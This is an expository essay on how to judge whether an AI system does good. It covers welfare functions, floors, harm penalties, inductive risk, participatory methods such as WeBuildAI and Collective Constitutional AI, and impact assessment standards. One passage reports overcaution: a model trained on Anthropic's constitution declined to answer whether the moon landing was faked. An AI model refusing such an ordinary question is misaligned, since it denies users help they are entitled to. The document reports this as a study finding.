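The number γ sets how strongly the rule favours the worse off. When γ is 0, the rule uses the plain sum, and when γ is 1, it uses the sum of logarithms. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. Systems A and B tie when γ is about 0.79, so two assessors who agree on every fact about the district could still choose different systems if one used 0.7 and the other 0.9. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a similar family of rules to study how a generative AI tool should respond, and when it should first ask the user a question, under different attitudes to inequality.

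With γ at 1 or above, reducing anyone to zero makes the total infinitely bad. *Eigenism*, a 2026 paper on ethics for humans and AI, therefore labels the logarithmic case "Absolute Rights", since no gain to people who are already well off could compensate for destroying someone. But the protection is absolute only at zero. A loss that leaves a person with very little lowers the total by a finite amount, so gains to others could still outweigh it. The formula also requires positive numbers, so it cannot handle lives so painful that they seem worse than no life at all.

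Maximin, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls's work on justice, ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is. If System B reached 99 of the 100 poor people and missed one, the lowest income would stay at 2,000, so maximin would rank B no higher than A, or than building nothing. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on, so it would again favour B.

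Developers often apply one of these rules without noticing. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that training a model to maximise average accuracy treats each correct prediction as an equal benefit and adds up the benefits. A model that is wrong about 5% of people gets the same score whether its errors are scattered across the country or all fall on one town. Rosenfeld and Xu write social welfare as an average of each person's benefit multiplied by a weight, and whoever sets the objective has to choose the weights, even if they choose equal ones.

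Their main example is a school that can give extra help to a limited number of students before a final exam. It trains a model on past students to predict who will pass if helped, then admits those students. This may produce the most passes, but it doesn't account for how much passing would be worth to each student, how the help is shared out, or whether the chosen students will turn up. Rosenfeld and Xu add that fairness constraints, which require a model to treat groups equally in some respect, don't solve this because they don't account for the total benefit. In the district, for example, reducing everybody to 2,000 would achieve perfect equality.

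The question also arises when an AI model allocates resources. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 language models distribute resources in a long simulation, and found that most prioritized efficiency, which led to severe inequality. A model's general ability poorly predicted how well it allocated. Those models are no longer current, but the result shows that an AI system may follow a rule for distributing resources even if its developer never chose one.

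### Floors that nobody may fall below

Now suppose System A also costs ten of the poor people 500 a year each, perhaps because it automates the odd jobs they relied on. Each person's income falls from 2,000 to 1,500.

Under the plain sum, A's total gain falls only from 900,000 to 895,000, which is still far more than B's. Under the logarithmic rule, the losses subtract about 2.9, leaving A at 19.3. That is less than B's 40.5, but A is still better than building nothing, as it is for any γ below about 1.65. A floor of 2,000 rules out A, so the developer must build B, build nothing or change A.

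Changing A might be easy. The ten people lose 5,000 between them, so the 900 who gain could cover the loss by paying less than 6 each. If someone actually pays the ten, A meets the floor and still has the larger total. A floor can therefore lead a developer to arrange compensation that the plain sum would not require, because A already succeeds on the plain sum without it.

Money can't make up for every loss, and Ruan's "flourishing value theory" therefore limits which gains can compensate for which losses. Ruan defines value as what a system adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it, and counts an AI system as net-positive only if it meets three conditions together:

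- Its overall value to society, adjusted for risk, is positive relative to a credible baseline.
- It breaches no floor for basic flourishing, agency, rights, distribution, safety or the planet.
- No group suffers severe or irreversible harm that the total conceals.

System A meets the first condition if income is a fair measure of value. It fails the second if 2,000 is the floor for basic flourishing, and it probably fails the third, because ten people lose a quarter of a very small income. The floor for agency covers things that income doesn't measure, such as freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent and the ability to leave or appeal to a human. Under this rule, a companion chatbot that users could not bring themselves to quit would not be net-positive, no matter how much they enjoyed it.

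Ruan's theory applies to the system together with the institution that uses it. Two firms might install identical AI agents that halve the hours needed for each unit of output. One dismisses staff quickly and makes the remaining staff work harder, while the other phases in the change, insures wages and shortens the working week. Their productivity gains could be the same, but the first firm is much more likely to push somebody below a floor.

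Floors also have drawbacks. A strict floor would rule out a system that lifted a million people out of poverty if it left one person slightly below the line. Almost any large system has some chance of leaving someone there, so a floor that allowed no risk would block nearly all of them. Ruan lists softer versions, including a steep penalty for breaches instead of a ban. A floor also needs a rule for people already below it. If the line in the district were 2,500, all 100 poor people would start below it, and a ban on pushing anyone across the line would not protect the ten who lose money. A sensible addition is a rule that nobody below the line may end up worse off.

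The result depends most on where the floor is set. With a floor of 1,500, A passes and wins. Ruan gives no formula for setting the level and leaves it to democratic, professional and community processes. This is honest, but it means the theory alone is not enough to decide whether to build A.

Fourie's form has no floors, so a good score in one domain can cancel out a bad one in another. It does protect small groups in another way, perhaps unintentionally, because its lowest band for scale covers every group of fewer than 10,000 people. The 900 who gain and the ten who lose both fall in that band. If assessors scored the two groups separately, they might give the gain 1 × 1 × 5 = 5 and the loss −2 × 1 × 5 = −10, and A would be rated harmful. In a country where a few thousand people lost and 20 million gained, the same method would give −10 for the loss and +25 for the gain.

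### Should a harm count for more than an equal benefit?

Some of the extra weight people give to harm follows from the rules above. On the logarithmic scale, someone on 2,000 loses 0.29 if they lose 500 but gains only 0.22 if they gain 500. It is an open question whether a developer should penalize harm further by multiplying every loss by some number λ greater than 1 before subtracting it from the gains.

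One argument for doing so is about responsibility. The developer of System A would make ten people poorer, but did not make the other 90 poor and arguably owes them less. Another is about consent, since the ten never agreed to lose money so that their neighbours could gain. A third is that a society can usually introduce a useful system a year late, but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Fourie discusses, argued that technology had given humanity the power to destroy itself, and that people should therefore use a "heuristic of fear", anticipating the worst outcomes to see what might go wrong.

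The reply is that withholding a useful system also has victims. Imagine a tool for reading chest scans that each year would save 30 patients who would otherwise have died, but cause the deaths of three whom doctors would have saved. A hospital that refused the tool to protect those three would let the other 30 die. To justify refusing by a penalty on harm alone, the hospital would have to give each death the tool causes more weight than ten deaths it prevents. People may overlook the 30 because their families would probably never learn that the tool could have helped, while the families of the three would know whom to blame.

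The reply is strongest when the same people face both the risk and the benefit. If nobody can tell in advance which patients the tool will fail, every patient has a better chance of surviving with it, and most would presumably choose it. The reply is weaker for System A, where the losers are identifiable and get nothing in return. It also depends on the estimate of 30 lives saved being accurate, and developers have an interest in overstating benefits. The fair comparison is with the best alternative, such as a second human reader, who might save 25 of the 30 and harm nobody.

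A penalty on harm also works differently from a floor. On the plain sum, the penalty λ would have to exceed 180 for System A to come out worse than building nothing, and few people would apply a penalty that large consistently to other decisions. Someone who rejects A more likely thinks that no gain to comfortable people can justify taking a quarter of a poor person's income, and a floor expresses that view more directly.

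### How much evidence is enough

This section has so far assumed that the effects are known. In practice, a developer must decide whether the evidence for them is good enough to act on, and that decision also involves values. Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In the classic statement of the argument, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) observes that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

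A simple calculation makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a system helps, R the cost of releasing it if it turns out to be harmful, and H the cost of holding it back if it would have helped. Releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, and holding it back has an expected cost of p × H. Release is the better choice when

p > R / (R + H)

The developer should be more than 90% sure that releasing the system is right if a wrong release would be nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, but only more than 50% sure if the two mistakes would be equally bad. H includes the people harmed by withholding the system, and R includes any extra weight given to harm. Two people who read the same trial results can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to release the system.

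One objection is that scientists should just report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which raises the same problem. Many philosophers found this unconvincing. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they can't avoid value judgements in practice.

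Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, offers the more practical answer that scientists make many of the important choices long before they report a result. Her main case is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, and missed effects lead to weak regulation, which harms people's health. Only a better study reduces both kinds of error, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

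Even counting the tumours required judgement. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers, from a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists, three times and got different totals. For the third count, which the paper industry requested, seven experts disagreed so much that they settled the doubtful cases by majority vote. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless, or every one as cancerous, has in effect decided which mistake is worse. People who label a chatbot's answers as helpful or harmful face similar borderline cases, and a developer who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which label they favoured in those cases.

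Douglas also explains why a study can miss a small group of victims. With 50 rats at each dose, researchers could not detect a chemical that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. The ten people who lose money under System A are also one in a hundred. A developer who surveyed 100 residents at random would miss all ten about a third of the time, and if the survey included one or two of them, the developer would probably attribute their losses to bad luck. An evaluation that finds no evidence of harm may therefore be of little use in judging whether the system breaches a floor.

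Douglas holds that values affect how much evidence someone should require before acting and which errors to guard against, but not whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this argument to machine learning, using the example of a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may give up on useful interventions. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help.

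### "AI for good" without a definition of good

Many AI projects make none of these choices explicit. Green (2018) argues in *Data Science as Political Action* that data scientists who work for "social good" have never defined the term and have hardly debated it, relying instead on rough assumptions, such as that crime and poverty are bad, and expecting to recognise good when they see it. As a result, the same label covers projects that hold police accountable and projects that help police predict crimes. In one of Green's examples, a university centre introduced a project by talking about terrorist groups such as ISIS, then published a paper on classifying gang crime in Los Angeles, using police data that Green considers notoriously biased. People who live under anti-gang policing might well consider the result a harm.

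Green wants data scientists to state what they think is good so that others can argue with it, but he does not want everyone to adopt one definition. He warns that if they don't state their views, the assumptions of powerful groups will pass for neutral facts. He makes an exception for Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research initiative with the specific aim of improving access to opportunity for people who have historically had little.

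Green argues that small improvements can lead in different directions. He is answering the common view that, since everyone agrees poverty is bad, people who can reduce it should get on with the work rather than wait for a perfect solution. He compares this approach to a "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the best next step and can therefore miss a much better result. For instance, American courts often make defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial. One reform replaces the payment with a computer-generated risk score, while another ends cash bail and pretrial detention. Both are partial reforms, but the first keeps detention and is meant to improve the choice of whom to detain, and Green fears that it makes the second less likely.

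The bail case shows that people who agree on a problem can disagree about what would count as solving it. But the claim that risk scores delay larger reforms is a prediction and needs its own evidence. People in jail today who would go free if courts used risk scores are also harmed when the scores are withheld.

Another reply is that Green's own standard is political. He judges projects by whether they reduce oppression, and a data scientist who thinks policing protects poor neighbourhoods could be just as open about her values and still build the crime-prediction tool. Green largely accepts this, since he expects people's values to differ. But it means his case for stating one's values is stronger than his case for the politics he recommends.

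Developers could also borrow a definition of benefit, as Fourie does with the Sustainable Development Goals. Many governments accept these goals, but developers would still need a way to choose between them when they conflict. For example, System A promotes prosperity but damages equality, and the goals include both.

Even a project that nobody objects to in principle, such as supplying clean water, needs a rule for combining gains and losses when there is only enough money to supply one of two villages, or when the new pipe drains a third village's well. Developers can publish the rule they use. The developer of System A, for example, might write that it counts yearly income, gives everyone's gains equal weight and sets no floor. The ten people who stand to lose 500 would then know which parts of the rule to object to.

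## Who should decide what counts as a benefit?

The ten people who would lose money under System A can object to its developer's rule, but the developer can ignore them. Someone has to decide which effects count as benefits and how much each matters. The main candidates are the developer, the people who use the system, everyone it affects, and elected bodies such as parliaments and city councils.

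### What gives each a claim

Developers understand the system best and can change it fastest. But they also profit from it, and few people trust them with the decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026).

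Users know what they want help with, so they have a strong claim to decide what counts as a benefit when a system affects only them. Often it affects other people too. When a landlord uses software to screen applicants, for example, it affects the applicants even though they aren't its users.

People affected by an AI system have a claim to decide what counts as a benefit because they live with the results, and they may know about problems that a developer would miss. But there may be millions of them, with conflicting interests, and many will never have heard of the system. Elected bodies can make decisions that bind everyone, and voters can remove their members. But these bodies work slowly and rarely examine a single product.

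These claims suit different decisions. The widower can judge for himself whether he enjoys his chatbot's company, and a parliament can set a floor that no system may push people below. The decision is harder when a system helps some people at the expense of others and no law settles the trade-off.

### The public interest as the result of a fair procedure

Theorists of the public interest, including Barry Bozeman and Virginia Held, ask how a community can work out its shared interests. According to Züger and colleagues, many of them think the people concerned must do this separately for each issue, through fair deliberation. Bozeman describes the pursuit of the public interest as "using open minds and sound, fair procedures" to approach an ideal that partly emerges during the process. The relevant public could be a village or the whole European Union, depending on the issue.

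Residents of the district would hear the developer's forecast, and the ten would explain what losing 500 a year would mean for them. The residents might approve System A with compensation, prefer System B, or reject both. Another district could fairly reach a different decision about the same software.

A fair procedure can still produce a bad result, since the 900 who gain could outvote the ten. Many theorists therefore combine the procedure with norms such as justice, which limit what a majority may do. Another safeguard, which comes from Rawls, is to have people choose rules without knowing how the rules will affect them personally. Anyone who might turn out to be one of the ten then has a reason to protect that group. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose rules for AI this way.

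Züger and colleagues use five criteria based on this theory. A project should publicly justify using AI rather than an alternative, promote equality, give affected people real influence over design and governance, meet technical standards, and let outsiders check its results. An auditor can apply most of these criteria without deciding what is best for the community.

### The case for experts and markets

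One objection is that deliberation is a poor way to establish facts. A hydrologist can predict better than the people at a town meeting whether extra fertiliser will reach a neighbour's well. Meetings also take time, and confident speakers can dominate them. Perhaps experts should instead estimate the effects and choose whatever does the most good.

But expertise about effects doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) cite software for scheduling school start times in Boston. It was supposed to reduce racial disparities, but it neglected other things that mattered to residents. They resisted it, and the city never adopted it. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can design an algorithm alone when everyone agrees on the measure, such as minimising volunteers' driving time.

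Defenders of markets would let customers decide, since people pay for what helps them and leave when it stops helping. OpenAI has made a version of this argument about its rules for models. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes the company as saying that developers who restrict users too much will be less competitive. Markets collect information from millions of people that no committee could gather, but they give more say to people with more money and none to people who are affected by a product but don't buy it.

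Experts are therefore most useful for forecasting effects, and sales for showing what buyers want. Developers who want other people's views on the trade-offs can use several methods, which differ in how much power they give those people.

### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, leaves the decision with designers but requires them to study other people's values. Designers identify the people the system affects, including non-users, and the values at stake. They interview or observe those people and examine which technical features support or undermine the values. Designers of the companion chatbot would talk to the widower's daughter as well as him. If both valued his friendships, the designers would have a reason to remove the message saying that the chatbot will miss him.

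Zhu and colleagues adapted the approach to algorithms, using Wikipedia bots as a case study. Their five-step process begins with understanding the people involved and ends with evaluating how accurate the algorithm is, what impact it has and whether people accept it. Lee and colleagues point out that designers still interpret what people tell them and make the trade-offs themselves.

### WeBuildAI: models that vote

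Lee and colleagues wanted people to make those trade-offs directly. Over a year, they worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff match each donation to a recipient organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, and volunteers deliver it. Staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

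Staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations took part in four main steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the food. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Software then learned how much weight the participant gave each factor.
2. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Fifteen people compared the two versions, and ten preferred the learned model.
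3. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. If there are m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points, and the software adds up the points from all the models. This is called the Borda rule.
4. A member of staff sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients and makes the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The three staff members who took part therefore had nearly half the votes.

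The researchers tested the 23 resulting models on 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Staff's choices | Models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 is maximum inequality) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
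| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

On these records, the models sent more food to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. But the simulation can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. It also can't show that participation caused the improvement, because Lee and colleagues compared the models with busy staff rather than with a formula written by one expert. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32.

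What participants learned is better evidence for the method. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, so the way researchers ask about values can change the answers they get.

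The people who eat the food took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process, so staff at recipient organisations represented their interests.

### Collective Constitutional AI: a public sample writes the rules

Food Rescue's participants weighed only a few factors, but a general-purpose model handles many kinds of requests. Anthropic developed a training method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles. The company normally chooses the principles, but for *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply them.

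The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that the training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

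To select among them, software divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement s by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". Suppose 70% of participants are in one group and 30% are in another. If 95% of the first group and 40% of the second agree with a statement, overall support is about 79%, but its GAC score is only 0.38. The researchers would have left it out because the effective cut-off was 0.723.

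This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule. But the formula protects only the groups the software finds, so a small minority scattered across both groups, such as people with a rare disability, could still lose every vote.

Huang and colleagues turned the statements into instructions and trained two models that differed only in whether their constitution used the public's principles or Anthropic's. The two lists shared roughly half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The models performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence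 that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

These models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date. The study did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also notes. Participants also did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict. For example, people who agree that a chatbot should be both honest and kind may disagree about what it should tell someone who has written a bad novel.

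### What AI companies have done since

Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for Claude 3. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), they largely agreed with the document, and the company changed parts of it where they disagreed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected some proposals as too risky, including custom political content and erotica.

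These are modest changes, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted democratic control of alignment. Researchers continue to propose stronger forms of democratic control. *Living constitutions* (2026) sets out a process for the public to keep revising a model's constitution. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using WeBuildAI's voting method in systems assembled from many contributors' models, though its researchers built and ran their own systems centrally.

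### Asking 81,000 users

Companies can also ask their users what they want. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 80,508 people from 159 countries, in 70 languages. Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

When people were asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, 19% mainly wanted to do better or more meaningful work, 14% wanted personal growth or better well-being, 14% wanted help managing their lives, and 11% wanted more free time. About 9% hoped that AI would solve problems such as disease or poverty. When asked follow-up questions, many people who had first talked about productivity turned out to want more time with their families. A company that recorded only their first answers might measure how many emails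 they send, when it should measure how many evenings they spend at home.

Participants often saw benefit and harm in the same use. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Overall, 81% of participants said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted.

That figure doesn't cover people who tried Claude and gave up, can't afford it, or lost work to someone who uses it. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants were active users who already found AI valuable, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. A larger sample of users would still not show what non-users think. If 30% of a country's people use a chatbot and 80% of those users think it does good, the share of the whole population who agree could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on the views of non-users.

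Anthropic's survey of Americans did include non-users. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would lead to job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it. The most common hope was curing diseases, which 48% of respondents put in their top three. The two studies asked different questions, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The survey was online, so it excluded people without internet access.

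### Token consultation, skewed samples and imperfect votes

Critics argue that much public participation is for show. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, described a "ladder" of citizen participation on which consultation without power counted as tokenism. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites Arnstein in warning that people may tire of repeated consultations that produce no tangible results. The criticism applies to any company that asks for opinions but remains completely free to ignore them.

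The best reply is to limit that freedom in advance. Before consulting anyone, a company can state which decisions are open, and afterwards it can publish every proposal with its reasons for accepting or refusing it. Refusing a dangerous proposal doesn't make the consultation a sham, but it probably is a sham if the public never changes anything the company wanted to keep. WeBuildAI went further by putting people's votes directly into the algorithm.

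Skewed samples are a problem for all these projects. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and nearly all the participants in WeBuildAI were white. Organisers can set quotas, recruit missing groups and give more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. Even an imperfect sample may be more varied than the few employees who would otherwise decide. But weighting can't recover the views of a group that nobody asked, and even a random sample can miss a small group, as a survey of the district could miss the ten. If a system could seriously harm a small group, its developer should approach that group directly.

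The mathematical objection comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet three reasonable conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another if everyone does, that the group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person always gets their way.

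The Borda rule breaks the condition about pairs, as an example from Lee and colleagues shows. One voter ranks three food pantries a, b, c, and another ranks them b, c, a. Pantry b wins with 3 points, a gets 2 and c gets 1. If c is closed, a and b tie with one point each, even though neither voter has changed their mind about a and b.

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, but people can still choose one whose failures they can accept. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners, so that researchers can apply established results about voting. Arrow's theorem also assumes that people only rank options, but they can say how strongly they feel, or discuss the options and change their minds. The theorem doesn't justify letting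 the developer decide alone, because one of its conditions is that no single person always gets their way.

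## How can developers forecast a system's impact before release?

Before people can argue about whether a system would do good, somebody has to predict what it would do. The example of the district with Systems A and B supplied that prediction, but real developers have to work out who would gain or lose, and how much. The usual method is an impact assessment, a documented process for identifying who a system may affect and how, and deciding what the developer will do about it.

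ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is the international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. It offers guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses them. Companies can't be certified for following it, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains, but they can be certified for their overall management of AI under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect people, so a company that wants the certificate has a reason to use 42005.

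### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose a company is building an assistant for the housing office whose applicants often send incomplete forms. The assistant would check each application, ask the applicant for anything missing and answer questions. The company might work through the standard's main steps like this.

| Step | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Legal duties, contracts, how risky the system looks | A full assessment during design, an update before launch, and a list of changes that call for another |
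| Scope | The system's parts; the company's role in supplying it | A boundary that covers the assistant and its link to the office's records |
| Responsibilities | Who has the skills, authority and access to information | Named people to run the assessment, consult others and sign it off |
| Thresholds for sensitive uses | Laws, ethical frameworks, public expectations | A rule that anything affecting who gets support goes to senior managers |
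| Intended and unintended uses | The system's purpose, abilities, data and setting | Intended: helping people complete forms. Unintended: caseworkers treating the assistant's queries as signs of fraud |
| Affected parties | The list of uses; local languages and conditions | Applicants, relatives and charities who help them, caseworkers, landlords |
| Benefits and harms | Those people's views; results from tests and similar systems | Each effect with its size and likelihood, and measures to deal with it |
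| Failures and misuse | Known weaknesses; how users predictably behave | What happens if the assistant wrongly tells someone they don't qualify |
| Approval | The written assessment | A decision to launch, change, escalate or stop |
| Monitoring | Complaints, results, changes in law or use | A revised assessment |

The timing step also covers changes after launch. In the final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC advises organisations to consider a new assessment when a system's users, data, performance, setting or legal context changes, and to finish it before making the change. If the housing office wanted the assistant to rank applicants by urgency, the company would, under this advice, consider a new assessment before adding that function.

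An organisation can also use a short assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one, in which case it should write down what it counts as high-risk. This is efficient, but the draft defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact. A company that sorts systems this way will look closely at the dangerous ones, and could skip the full assessment for a harmless assistant that helps nobody.

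The draft defines an unintended use as any use the system was not designed for, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as misuse that results from the predictable behaviour of intended users. An applicant who guesses at an income figure because the assistant keeps asking for one is an example of such misuse. A criminal who uses the assistant to extract other people's records is not an intended user, so the company would be wise to add attacks by outsiders to its list.

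According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, assessors should use the later steps to estimate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact, consult people affected directly and indirectly, and specify who signs off and when outsiders must validate the result. CMS often describes these steps as requirements, but the standard itself is only guidance.

Benefits appear beside harms throughout, which is unusual among instruments of this kind. But an annex sorts both under objectives such as accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability, security, privacy and environmental impact, most of which are qualities of a system. A benefit such as "eligible people get their money six weeks sooner" doesn't fit neatly under any of them, so an assessor who only filled in the listed categories could leave out the main reason for building the assistant.

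The standard's table of contents also has no heading for alternatives to the system or for what would happen without it, so the company would need to add both. ISO/IEC says in the introduction that organisations can use assessments to assure affected people that they have appropriately considered a system's impacts. A company could give that assurance sincerely and still have little evidence that the assistant will help.

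### How other instruments treat benefits

Canada requires federal officials to assess their automated decision systems (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023, *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*). Officials answer a questionnaire that gives points for features that increase the system's potential impact, and separate points for safeguards. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their available points, the impact score falls by 15%. A system that scored 55% of the maximum would drop to 46.75%, which moves it from Level III to Level II on a four-level scale. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as review by outside experts.

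The Canadian score measures how much caution a system needs. Officials describe the expected benefits in words, and departments must later publish information on how well the system meets its programme's objectives.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In its "map" step, an organisation records a system's intended purpose, identifies its potential benefits and harms, and estimates how likely and how large each would be. In a later step, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead.

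The EU's fundamental rights assessment, which some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out once the postponed duties apply, has a narrower aim. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) lists the assessment's contents as affected groups, risks of harm, human oversight and strategies for managing risk. A bank would have to describe whom its credit-scoring system might treat unfairly, but would not have to show that the system judges borrowers better than the bank's old method.

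IEEE 7010, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2020), is intended to have a positive effect on human well-being. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes the standard's process, in which developers analyse likely effects with users and other affected people, choose indicators of well-being, collect data on them, use the results to improve the system, and then repeat these steps.

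Havrda and Rakova imagine a company that makes an assistant that suggests games and reading for parents and children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families most, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children. Under this approach, it would choose how to measure both possible effects before a pilot and keep collecting data afterwards. Havrda and Rakova add that the company would still need social science methods to show that the assistant caused any change.

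| Instrument | Must users state benefits? | Must they quantify them? | Must they check them later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Recommended | Size and likelihood recommended | Review recommended |
| Canada's questionnaire | Yes | No, the score concerns risk | Departments must publish information on effectiveness |
| NIST's map step | Recommended | Size and likelihood recommended | Recommended, in later steps |
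| EU fundamental rights assessment | No | No | No, updates concern risks |
| IEEE 7010 | Recommended | Recommended, through indicators | Recommended, through repeated data collection |

IEEE's process comes closest to testing a forecast, but it is voluntary. Of the five, only Canada's requires anyone to report on benefits, and it covers only the federal government's own systems.

### Evidence on how assessments work

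Researchers know more about the forms for impact assessments than about their results. Stahl and colleagues searched academic databases and the web, contacted 242 organisations active in AI, and gathered 181 documents by September 2021. Most discussed AI impact assessment without explaining how to do it, or used AI in some other kind of assessment. Only 38 gave practical guidance on assessing AI itself. Universities produced 16 of them, public bodies nine, and companies or industry groups five.

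Human rights came up most often in the 38 documents, followed closely by ethics and data protection. Fewer dealt with safety or security, and fewer still with the environment. Effects on jobs appeared only once or twice, although they are among the public's main worries. Only one document separated short-, medium- and long-term risks. Few documents mentioned penalties for organisations that skipped the assessment.

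Most of the documents began with the benefits of AI, then presented the assessment as a way to keep them while managing the downsides. Stahl and colleagues object that the world might be better off without some AI systems. A form that starts from the benefits also assumes the claim a developer should be testing.

Stahl and colleagues found that grading could be highly subjective and that it was unclear whether assessments led to the promised improvements. They reviewed instructions for assessments rather than completed assessments, so they could not determine how often forecasts came true.

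Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs tested their template on people who might use it. They first interviewed two compliance experts, then revised the design with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts until further sessions revealed no significant new problems. The template has sections for the system's use, risks, mitigation strategies, benefits and governance. The team then filled it in for a real app meant to improve meetings by monitoring employees' behaviour in them.

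Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared this report with one modelled on existing forms. They found the new report more complete and broader in scope, and about equally adaptable to other systems and roles. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged between 3.87 and 4.12 on the four qualities the team had aimed for.

These results are opinions about a document, and nobody checked whether meetings improved or whether the listed risks occurred. The comparison report also left out the list of benefits, so readers were likely to find it narrower. All eight practitioners worked for the same company. The paper describes them as new to the project, but their listed ages, degrees and specialisms almost exactly match those of eight people who helped design the template. Either the table is wrong or some of them were rating their own work.

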